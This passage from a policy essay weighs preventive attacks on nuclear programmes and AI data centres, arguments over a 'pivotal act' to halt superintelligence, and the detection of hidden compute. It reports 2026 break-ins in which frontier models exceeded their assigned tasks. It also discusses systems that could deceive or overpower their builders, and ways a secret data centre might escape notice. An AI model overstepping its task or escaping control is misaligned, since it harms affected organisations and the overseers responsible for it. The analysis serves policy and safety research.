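Iraq never replaced the reactor. Begin's defenders conclude that the raid kept Saddam from having a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that Osiraq was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed any attempt. They add that the raid made Iraq try harder. The political scientist Dan Reiter cites estimates that the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and technicians to 7,000 after the attack. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, argues that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm plan, and that the raid pushed Saddam into a secret programme to enrich uranium.

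Saddam might have started the hidden programme even without the raid, and it still had not produced a bomb ten years later. The raid probably closed Iraq's most visible route to a bomb and increased its effort on a hidden one. In the 1991 Gulf War, American bombers did not attack some nuclear sites because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. Inspectors found and dismantled most of the programme after Iraq lost the war, with a degree of access that no country would grant voluntarily.

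Syria was a simpler target. In 2007 it was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Ehud Olmert, then Israel's prime minister, asked George W. Bush to bomb it, but Bush refused because he expected "severe blowback". Israel destroyed the reactor in September, before it started operating. Hardly any foreign leaders objected, and Syria bulldozed the ruins. Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, not to retaliate. A single night's bombing seems to have ended the project for good. Syria did not rebuild the reactor, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war.

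### Software and bombs against Iran

Iran had more facilities than Iraq or Syria, and it could build its own centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The first major attack on these facilities used a computer program called Stuxnet, which damaged about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the Natanz plant in late 2009 and early 2010. Neither the United States nor Israel has formally admitted responsibility, but few experts doubt that they worked together on the attack.

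Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. The operation killed no one, but the malware spread to computers around the world, where security researchers found it. Iran then invested more in its own hackers, whom American officials later blamed for cyberattacks on U.S. banks.

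In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen of its nuclear scientists. The United States joined in on 22 June, when its bombers hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a complex at Isfahan. Donald Trump said the attack had "obliterated" the sites. In an early assessment that leaked within days, American intelligence analysts estimated a delay of only a few months, while the Pentagon's spokesman later said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

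The estimates differed partly because satellites can photograph a collapsed roof but not what people removed from the building beforehand. Just before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors could not confirm afterwards where the uranium was, and Iran restricted their access. The two governments reported more than a thousand deaths in Iran and about thirty in Israel.

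The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026) reports that Iran responded by firing a barrage of drones and missiles at the Gulf states. An attack that kills a head of state has wider aims than destroying centrifuges, so we can't infer from the second war how much of the 2025 delay was left. But it began only eight months after the first, and the two governments evidently did not think bombing three sites had been enough.

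### When states attack and when they hold back

These are the best-known cases and may not be typical, so Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, listed every occasion between 1941 and 2000 when a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to attack if they thought a rival might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

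That finding is a problem for anyone who expects the severe consequences an attacker would face to prevent war over AI. However, such consequences can decide individual cases without producing a clear pattern across all of them. Fuhrmann notes that the United States decided against bombing North Korea in 1994 partly because of the likely military consequences. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, and Indian officials later mentioned fear of condemnation as one reason for their restraint.

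Attacks on nuclear programmes seem to be getting more common. Horschig's *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye*, a newer dataset of preventive attacks from 1942 to 2023, shows an overall rise. The dataset ends before the attacks of 2025 and 2026.

Peacetime attacks up to 2007 delayed nuclear programmes, but usually not by much. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombs often missed or the attacker did not know where the important facilities were. Even a single plant could take several attempts to disable. Between 1942 and 1944 the Allies repeatedly attacked Germany's supply of heavy water, which it needed for reactor research and got from one factory in occupied Norway. Hundreds of bombs dropped in November 1943 set production back by only a few months. Attacks have tended to work best long before the target was close to building a bomb, which is also when they are hardest to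 justify.

All the non-nuclear states in Fuhrmann's survey that suffered attacks were undemocratic. He also mentions one attack on a nuclear-armed state's facilities, in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed by a wide margin. OpenAI and Google are in a democracy that has thousands of nuclear warheads, so we can infer very little about the likelihood of a foreign attack on them from the frequency of past attacks.

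### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Iran, which is not in the G20, showed in 2026 that a middling military power could put an American technology company's data centres out of action. In the first days of the war, its drones directly struck two facilities in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed close enough to an AWS site in Bahrain to damage it, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, citing Reuters, calls the strike in the Emirates the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre.

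AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so customers' usual backup plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Some banking services went down. The strikes also damaged the buildings' power supplies, and the water used to put out the fires caused further damage.

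Iran kept targeting such sites. Its Revolutionary Guards threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple, and the next day a strike reportedly hit an Amazon facility in Bahrain, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. In April Amazon lost a second availability zone in Bahrain, and its whole cloud region there went offline. In July Iran claimed a cruise missile attack, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). By then Amazon had been unable to run the region for three months, so even a successful attack would have changed little for its customers.

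On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the zones in the Emirates. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that work continued on the other two zones in the Emirates, more than six months after the first strikes. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Since March it had been advising customers in Bahrain to move, and most had done so before the region failed. Others with backups restored their services elsewhere.

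The strikes therefore disabled buildings for a long time without stopping most of the work customers did in them. They confirm the claim by supporters of MAIM that ordinary data centres are physically vulnerable, and they show that backup systems designed for accidents can fail against an enemy who hits several sites in a week. But these were general cloud facilities, and none of the reports describes an interrupted training run for a frontier model. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

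Iran also had much less to lose than a country at peace. The United States and Israel were already bombing it, so attacking an American company's buildings added little to the retaliation it faced. The sites it hit were in small neighbouring states rather than in the United States.

*Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, says the Emirates are revising plans for a major AI data-centre project and may disperse its buildings, put some underground and make them blast-resistant. As with Iraq after 1981, the first successful attack may make later ones harder.

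### How AI compares as a target

The table compares the earlier targets with frontier AI. The entries are simplified, and the last row describes American and Chinese developers together.

| Target | Places to disable | How the target could recover | Target's strength against the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | Ships and ports on three continents | Change flags at once | Weak (Brazil, Portugal) to strong (United States, France) |
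| Iraq, 1981 | One reactor | Find a new supplier, or start a secret programme over several years | Weaker, no nuclear weapons |
| Syria, 2007 | One reactor | Start again with foreign help | Much weaker, no nuclear weapons |
| Iran, 2009–26 | At least three main sites | Build new centrifuges in months or years | Weaker, no nuclear weapons |
| Frontier AI | Many large data centres with different owners | Move work to other sites in days, replace chips in months | Equal or stronger, nuclear-armed |

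Israel destroyed Iraq's only suitable reactor in one raid, but no single raid could do the same to AI. The largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s, judging by Epoch AI's comparison with Huawei's Horinger site (81,000 ÷ 0.07). That is at most 7% of the world's AI compute. If the total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, new chips would make up for the loss in about three weeks. SpaceX would lose a large part of its compute and might fall many months behind, but its competitors could continue their work.

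Replacing a wrecked site takes longer than replacing its share of the world's compute, but it may not take very long. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI filled a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. Amazon's much slower recovery in the Gulf shows how far continuing attacks can delay repairs. An attacker who wanted lasting results would have to keep attacking, as the Allies did in Norway, which would mean a long war with the country that owned the data centres.

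The bombing of Osiraq left Iraq's scientists alive, and they worked on enrichment instead. In a dataset described by Georgia Tech, at least four countries captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programmes. Iran's programme survived such killings because Iran had trained many people and written down what they knew. AI knowledge would be even harder to remove, since much of it is public and finished models are easy to copy. Much as a slave trader could switch to a different flag, a company that loses one site can rent another abroad.

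The strength of the target probably matters most. Israel attacked states that could not destroy it, and Britain burned ships in Brazil's harbours but gave way to the United States. The United States or China might well be able to stop a visible frontier AI project in a small country without nuclear weapons, perhaps for years if the project had one main site and foreign suppliers. Neither has a precedent for stopping such a project in the other. The closest case is Britain's long dispute with the United States over searches at sea, which ended only when the Americans had their own reasons to agree.

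## Arguments about a pivotal project

No state today can reliably make the United States or China stop developing AI. A pivotal project, like the one in the Xi scenario, would be an attempt to gain that ability by building an AI system far ahead of everyone else's.

### The case for a pivotal act

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as a large task that prevents other people from building an unaligned AI that destroys the world. An AI is aligned if it reliably does what its builders intend. Yudkowsky writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of what people can. But the systems he fears are far more capable than people, so his argument also covers ASI.

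The argument starts from the premise that time is limited. AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build a dangerous system. Yudkowsky supposes that five other developers could destroy the world two years after the leading developer could. If all the powerful developers held back, they would only postpone this, unless progress in both chips and algorithms stopped completely worldwide. A careful developer that builds a weak, safe system doesn't solve the problem either, because a careless one may build a dangerous system six months later.

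Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that most AI runs on. He offers it as a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need, not as a recommendation. He chose an example he could disown because he expects every real candidate to remain politically unacceptable.

He also thinks there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning that no harmless AI system could stop everyone else from building ASI. If one could, people could probably do it now without the system's help. They can't, so the system would have to do things that its builders could not work out for themselves, and a system that capable is dangerous if its aims are wrong. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because AI systems might be useful because they are cheap and numerous rather than brilliant. Thousands of copies of a fairly ordinary system could check the records of every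 large data centre, which no human staff could do. Someone would still have to act on the findings, which is the hardest part for a state acting alone.

Some alignment researchers define a pivotal act more strictly, as one that will still make a large positive difference in a billion years. They want to stop people from calling every useful project pivotal. By that standard, a two-year delay to ASI would not count unless somebody used the time to do something decisive.

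### A system for one task

Few supporters of pivotal acts think anyone will soon know how to align a fully general superintelligence. They have instead looked for a limited system that is strong enough to carry out one pivotal act and aligned only well enough for that. It would need to finish a defined job without terrible side effects and then stop, but it would not need to fully understand human values or run a country.

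One suggestion is to use AI to make fast-running digital copies of careful researchers' brains. The copies could do decades of alignment research in far less time. They could also monitor AI projects around the world, so that people could intervene in the few dangerous ones without destroying everyone's chips. This would be less violent than burning GPUs, but nobody yet knows how to copy a human brain.

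Yudkowsky doubts that builders can limit a system's abilities to a single narrow task. He points out that any method for driving red cars also works for blue ones. Similarly, a system that could defeat every rival's AI project would probably have many of the abilities needed to defeat an army, and its builders would have to rely on it never using them. He compares running such a system to running a nuclear reactor, which melts down if its operators stop controlling it.

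The project's developers also couldn't rehearse the whole act, since even one failed attempt would alert everybody. They would have to train the system on safer work and hope that its good behaviour carried over. Some faults might appear only once it was capable of deceiving or overpowering them. Yudkowsky thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He worries that the developers have no such textbook and must succeed on the first dangerous attempt.

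On a broader view of what counts as pivotal, an ordinary moratorium would also be a pivotal act if it lasted until researchers had solved alignment. Limited AI systems could help governments enforce it by improving computer security and chip monitoring, and could make it easier to live with by continuing useful work such as drug research. This sounds much less alarming than burning GPUs, but if one government held superhuman means of enforcement, the others would have had no say and might see little difference between the two.

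The broader view also weakens the case for a project. If any successful halt is a pivotal act, then "someone must carry out a pivotal act" means only that someone must stop ASI, not that they must build a powerful AI system to do it.

### What the project would need

A state would need a lead over everyone else and would have to keep the work secret, or at least protect it from attack. Its system would have to be strong enough to stop all rivals and still obey its operators. The leader would also have to be willing to use the system and then stop. A state might meet any one of these conditions, but several of them conflict with each other.

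Secrecy slows a project and so reduces its lead. Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that extreme security is expensive, may put off the best researchers, and concentrates the work in one place, where an enemy could destroy it in a single attack. Suppose an American project is two years from its goal at the companies' normal pace and seven months ahead of China. If secrecy slows the work by a fifth, the project takes 30 months (24 ÷ 0.8). A Chinese project working at the normal pace would finish in 31 months, which would leave the Americans one month to test the system, decide whether to act, and act.

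The closest competitors of an American government project would be American companies, which are probably less than seven months apart. The government could take over one company and order the rest to stop, but everyone would notice. If it let the others carry on, one of them might reach ASI first.

Katzke and Futerman think rivals would probably discover a secret project from its energy use, buildings, supply chains and the movements of researchers. The Soviet Union obtained important information even from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. But the Soviet Union hid most of a huge biological weapons programme for nearly two decades. An AI project might also be easier to disguise than a bomb factory, because its data centre can serve ordinary customers too. Foreign spies would know that the data centre existed but might not know what its owners intended.

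Control also takes time. Each month of testing makes the system safer but gives rivals another month to catch up. A leader who believed a rival was about to finish would be under great pressure to use a system that their own scientists did not yet trust.

The leader would then have to order an act against every other country's AI projects, including those of allies. If the leader backed out, the country would have the most dangerous system in the world, and AI development elsewhere would continue. If the act worked, the country would be the only one with such a system, at a time when the system could bring it enormous wealth and military power. For a lasting worldwide halt, the leader and all later leaders would have to refuse to develop the system further. They could hardly dismantle it, because they might need it to enforce the halt for decades.

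If a smaller G20 country somehow got this far, stronger states would be tempted to seize the system and the people who built it. They would also have a legal grievance if the country had destroyed their companies' property.

The most basic problem with a pivotal project is that the state has to build nearly the same thing it wants to forbid. If nobody can control ASI, the state's project threatens everyone as much as a rival's does. If the state can control ASI, others may be able to as well, and its case for stopping them depends on how much it distrusts them. A government could claim without contradiction that it was more careful than the rest and would use its system only once. But every other developer could say the same, and the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were also worried about dangerous AI when they started building it.

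Whether such a gamble makes sense depends on how bad the alternative is. Let P be the chance of human extinction if the state does nothing, s the chance that the project succeeds and removes the danger, and c the chance that the project itself causes extinction. In every other case, the danger stays at P. The project lowers the total risk only if

c × (1 − P) < s × P

If P is 10%, the project has to be more than nine times as likely to succeed as to kill everyone. If P is 50%, it only has to be more likely to succeed than to kill everyone. If P is 90%, it is worth trying even if it is eight times as likely to kill everyone as to succeed. This explains why Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is nearly certain on the present course, would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a slightly less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. A government that put P at 10% would consider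 the same risk far too dangerous. The formula leaves out the risk of war, which would make the project look worse at any value of P.

### Critch's objections

Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, argues against the idea that an AI company should plan to shut down all its competitors by force. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after someone builds a safe AGI, an unsafe one will probably follow. But he denies that the first company must therefore stop the others itself, because he thinks that well before AGI it will probably have surprising abilities it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help to bring in regulation.

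He also argues that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. The company would have to hire people who could tolerate its hostility to the rest of the world. They would get on badly with other institutions and, as the staff grew, with each other. If they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Competitors who heard of the plan, perhaps from former employees, would fear for their own safety and take more risks to finish first.

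Critch objects to AGI developers preparing ways to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but not to humanity doing so. A state is therefore a better candidate than a company, because it has legal authority to use force and, in a democracy, answers to voters. But that authority ends at its borders. The Chinese government would see a secret American project much as a company's competitors would see its plan, except that China has nuclear weapons. Critch's points about racing and fear are, if anything, stronger for states.

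Critics replied that people plan pivotal acts because they expect most institutions to ignore the danger. Telling them to leave the job to the United Nations doesn't help if nobody can persuade the United Nations to do it. As one commenter put it, "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another argued that the less political power a group has, the more technical power it needs. By that reasoning, the United States is both the state best placed to build a pivotal system and the one that needs it least, because its government could stop most production of AI chips through ordinary orders.

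In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes dividing the work among many states and companies. Together they might build a kind of immune system for the internet, with much better computer security and devices that shut down equipment running rogue AI. Each would do only part of the work, so no one would have to fear a single group suddenly remaking the world. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that such a system would need something like a world dictatorship to monitor every computer, and he asked what would happen to countries that refused. He thought Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. This complaint is fair, but it also applies to a lone state, which would have to monitor the world's computers for decades after its first act.

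Another supporter of pivotal acts argued that making a project safer does not necessarily make the world safer. A careful project that takes on partners and procedures is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but it may finish after a careless one. Critch's approach works best if there is time for it, and a government that believes there is time has less reason to start a pivotal project.

A contributor to *pivotal acts means something specific* would drop the concept. He thinks it draws an artificial line between acts that settle everything and acts that don't, and encourages people to look for heroic acts, although people mostly make complex systems safer in other ways. He also thinks it replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. This criticism is useful to a state that wants to stop ASI. An export control or a domestic ban may gain only months or a few years, so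 it fails the strict test for a pivotal act, but several such delays could still matter a great deal if they overlapped with serious negotiations.

### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build ASI is extremely dangerous if the two assumptions behind the case for racing are true. These are that ASI would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this. The paper doesn't defend either assumption.

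Rivals would then have the motive for sabotage that MAIM relies on. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war, and they find a problem with each. If its rivals didn't understand what ASI means, they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might deceive its rivals about its progress, but Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work. If China thought its own chances of winning were good enough not to risk an attack, the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

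The same assumptions make it more likely that the builder loses control. If ASI arrived gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene in time, so a decisive advantage probably requires very fast improvement. Control methods that worked on last month's system might then fail on this month's. If they did, the builder would face a system that could defeat the world's strongest armies, including the builder's own.

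If a country won the race to ASI, the few people who controlled the ASI would have as great a power advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies, which would make a coup much easier. A country that raced to protect democracy from China could therefore lose its own democracy. The risk would be at least as great with a pivotal project, because it would have to limit control to very few people to stay secret.

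Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back if p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. The payoffs are illustrative, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

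They also give a case in which a state would race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it races, because 10% is the smaller risk. If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese ASI to 5%, it should hold back.

This is a strong argument against a race between two countries, but it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky. His time limit comes from the growing number of groups that could build ASI. Trust between Washington and Beijing would not remove that limit, but it would give them a chance to control chips together. Two governments that controlled most of the world's compute could hold off smaller groups much longer than either could alone. A secret pivotal project would put that chance at risk. If Beijing became 90% sure that Washington had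 one, p would fall to 10%, and on these figures Beijing should race.

Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic that inspectors could tell an ASI project from civilian AI. They expect such a project to need the largest data centres and to have few ties to the rest of the economy. But the companies that openly aim at superintelligence also sell general-purpose models to millions of people and train them in the same buildings. An inspector who could count the chips fairly easily might still find it very hard to identify the forbidden training run.

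### What a leading state could promise

Perhaps the leader could persuade its rivals not to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it easily could. A pivotal act might just be consistent with that promise, because a state could stop its rivals' AI projects and leave their governments, armies and territory alone. But the rivals would have to believe in advance that it would do only that.

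Two problems make such a promise hard to believe. An incentive that keeps a country to its promise today may not matter once AI has made the country vastly richer and stronger. The country's intentions may also change, through elections or because its leaders come to enjoy their new power. The table compares some of the measures that Patell and Guest discuss with the needs of a secret pivotal project.

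| Measure | How it might reassure rivals | Difficulty for a secret pivotal project |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise of restraint | Breaking it would cost the state its reputation | A state that can overpower its critics may not care |
| Costly gesture made now | It suggests the state is sincere | An aggressive state would pay just as willingly to avoid an attack |
| AI chips kept in another country | The host could seize or destroy them if the state broke its word | The host might discover the project and could halt it |
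| AI rules that require respect for sovereignty | The system would refuse to help threaten other states | It might refuse the pivotal act too |
| Weapons that can respond only to aggression | The state could not use them to strike first | A pivotal act would be a first strike, unless building AI counted as aggression |
| Stronger oversight by Congress | More people could object to an attack | More people would know about the project |

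Patell and Guest consider the last-resort measures, such as holding chips abroad, speculative and do not expect the United States to accept them today. The more ordinary measures are ill suited to a secret project. For example, they suggest that, for weapons derived from AI, the Pentagon give up its power to report on its most sensitive programmes to only a handful of people in Congress. Anyone running a secret pivotal project would almost certainly want to use that power.

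Rivals would also need evidence that the AI systems they knew about could not or would not threaten them, and that no other systems existed. Both claims are hard to verify even when the government making them is honest, and a government with a secret project would be lying if it said it had no other systems.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are uncertain. A foreign government may doubt that AI can give anyone such dominance, that the United States is close to it, or that the United States would abuse it. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war. But if that government discovered a secret pivotal project, it would lose most of those doubts at once, because it would learn that American officials believed such dominance was possible, were working towards it and planned to use it.

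An open project would be easier to reconcile with these measures. The leading state could announce what it was building and, before using it, negotiate with the others over how much proof of safety to require and what the system would be allowed to do. Rivals might fairly readily accept a system that did medical research but object to one that policed their data centres. The announcement would also give them plenty of warning if they preferred to attack the project rather than negotiate.

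### Break-ins and automated research in 2026

Some of the premises behind a pivotal project look stronger than they did in 2022, when Yudkowsky and Critch were arguing about them. After the break-ins by frontier models in 2026, the idea that an AI system could disrupt a foreign organization is no longer far-fetched. But stopping well-guarded projects in many countries at once, and keeping them stopped, is still much harder than breaking into a website, and defenders can also use AI to find their own weaknesses.

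The evidence is mixed on whether automating AI research would give a pivotal project the very large lead it needs. AI systems already write some of their developers' internal code. Patell and Guest note that if AI systems take over much more of the research, a small lead could grow into a very large one. The measured American lead over China, which has averaged about seven months, hasn't shown such growth. Faster automation might change this, but it would also leave the leader less time to understand each system before building the next.

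The break-ins are evidence that the project would struggle to control its system. A pivotal system would have to keep to a single task while being able to defeat every rival, and much weaker systems have not reliably kept to theirs. The laboratories did detect these incidents, and a government project might take more care than a company in a hurry. But correcting today's models would offer only limited reassurance if, as Yudkowsky expects, some faults appear only in much more capable ones. A break-in by the pivotal system could also end the project's secrecy, since a foreign government that found the system in its computers would want to know who had built it.

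## Technical estimates: hidden and small projects

A government enforcing a halt would have to look for hidden AI work, as would a government searching for a rival's pivotal project. Even if a ban, embargo, ultimatum or attack stopped every known large AI project, a secret site might carry on, and so might the kind of small group that worried the LessWrong commenter.

The danger from a hidden project depends on how much compute it can gather before anyone finds it, and on how quickly the compute needed to build ASI falls.

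### What gives a data centre away

A large data centre is hard to hide mainly because it uses so much electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and in 2023 only about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts. An intelligence agency could check that many sites one by one.

A supply of that size needs a substation and high-voltage lines, which show up even on publicly available satellite images. The builders could bury the lines, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, points out that the digging would take a long time and be visible to satellites. They could also generate power on the site. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government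 with a nuclear navy already has the technology. Or they could put the chips inside a factory that always uses a lot of power, which is why the draft suggests inspecting every aluminium smelter.

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. *How to Catch a GPU* identifies cooling equipment as the main feature that distinguishes data centres from other buildings, and infrared cameras can detect the waste heat. An underground site still has to get rid of its heat, and its excavation is visible in satellite images, though analysts can't always tell from the images whether it is for a data centre or a bunker.

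*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers' records could also reveal a hidden data centre, because it contains many specialised parts besides AI chips. It also needs researchers, electricians and cooling technicians, any of whom might disclose it. Underwater or very secure sites would be much harder to find, and a state could hide a room full of chips inside a data centre it had declared.

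*How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites. A government with spies and its own satellites should find more.

### How large a hidden site could be, and for how long

Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Researchers at MIRI think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

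Ten thousand chips running at the speed used earlier for the Sanders–Casar bill would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. That is about six times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4 and roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025. A site that satellites might miss could therefore train a strong model, though it would take far longer than a leading company.

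A major state could try to hide a larger project. It could probably get enough untraced chips, since *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Researchers at MIRI think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Electrical power is the tighter limit. A reasonable guess at the upper end is about 100,000 chips running on something like a naval reactor, at a military base where unexplained construction is normal. Without a government's protection, a private group could hardly hide about 1,000.

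There is no good estimate of how soon anyone would find such a site. MIRI's draft sets a timetable for governments to register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. But these are targets for governments searching their own territory with the help of foreign inspectors, and a government hiding its own project would not search thoroughly.

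Secret nuclear sites are probably a better guide. Syria had been building its reactor at al-Kibar for about six years when Israel and the United States confirmed in 2007 what it was. Iran had been working on the enrichment plant at Fordow for two or three years when Western governments exposed it in 2009. These are only two cases, and they leave out any sites that were never found. A hidden data centre would use more power than either site but might look like an ordinary commercial building.

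### Why the same ability needs less compute each year

Researchers count better model designs, training data and training methods together as algorithmic progress. This progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given ability, and their estimates of the reduction range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses the threefold figure, which comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They gathered results showing how well more than 200 language models built between 2012 and 2023 predicted ordinary text. They then fitted a formula that separates the effect of larger models and more data from the effect of being built later. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, which is slightly less than a threefold reduction a year. Their margin of error runs from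 five to fourteen months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

Epoch AI's researchers later estimated the figure at about sixfold by comparing newer models on a scale that combines many tests. Such tests measure skills like mathematics and programming, so the estimate includes gains from the later stages of training.

The highest estimate comes from one of the MIRI draft's four authors, who looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of test score, he tracked the least compute any developer had used to reach it. For the typical (median) level, that amount fell by a factor of 16 each year. When he averaged the levels and gave more weight to those he trusted most, it fell by a factor of 60. He described the analysis as quick and possibly badly mistaken.

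The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues left out the later stages of training, where much recent progress has happened. The 16–60 range follows only the most efficient model at each level. Some of those models were distilled from larger ones, and the calculation leaves out the compute that someone else used to train the larger models.

A hidden project trying to build the first ASI would have no existing ASI to copy, so the highest figures are a poor guide to its progress. A figure between threefold and sixfold seems more relevant, though even that may be too fast for a small site. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested many of the improvements from 2012 to 2023 and found that much of the gain appears only in large training runs. Small models had improved far more slowly than the usual figures imply.

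### When a hidden project would catch up

Suppose ASI would need G times as much compute today as a hidden project can gather, and that algorithmic progress divides the requirement by a each year. The project can build ASI after t years, where

t = log G ÷ log a

The table gives the wait in years for three gaps. The first row shows the wait if a halt slowed progress to half the usual threefold figure.

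| Yearly progress (a) | Gap of 100 | Gap of 1,000 | Gap of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 11.4 | 17.0 | 22.7 |
| 3× | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 16× | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The rate of progress matters more than the size of the gap. If progress is threefold a year, a gap a hundred times larger takes only about four more years to close. At that rate, a state that destroyed 90% of a hidden project's chips would delay it by about two years, and by less if progress were faster.

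New chips would shorten the wait. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the yearly gain in computing per watt at about 1.6-fold. If a site with a fixed power supply could keep replacing its chips, that gain and threefold algorithmic progress would give a combined gain of 4.8-fold a year, closing the thousandfold gap in 4.4 years. An embargo on new chips would prevent this speedup, even if the installed chips kept running.

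Slow detection makes the problem worse. If a site stays hidden for two to six years, as the nuclear sites did, threefold annual progress would let it do what initially required a site 9 to 729 times its size.

These figures all depend on G, which nobody knows. If ASI needs a million times more compute than a hidden site can gather, closing the gap would take nearly eight years even with sixfold progress each year. There may already be no gap if ASI needs only new ideas and today's hardware.

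### Would a halt slow the research?

Past progress came from an industry with enormous resources, and a halt would remove many of them. Most research ideas don't work, and researchers need compute to find the ones that do. Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute OpenAI paid for in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than the final training of models it released. A hidden project with 10,000 chips would have to divide them between experiments and training. If many improvements work only at large scale, the project might not be able to test them.

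A hidden or small project would also have fewer people to learn from. Researchers at rival companies still build on published papers and open models, and they take ideas with them when they change jobs. A widespread halt would stop most of this and reduce the number of people who enter the field. In a post on states that stay outside its proposed agreement, MIRI estimates that a country with little compute would need many years to make up for other countries' hardware advantage through better algorithms.

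But a limit on compute also rewards efficiency, and some opponents of a pause expect it to push researchers towards very efficient algorithms, which are the hardest kind of progress to police. If only the United States halted, there would be little reason to expect any slowdown, because Chinese companies would keep experimenting and publishing, and a hidden project anywhere could use their results. AI systems that can do research would help a secret team make up for its small staff.

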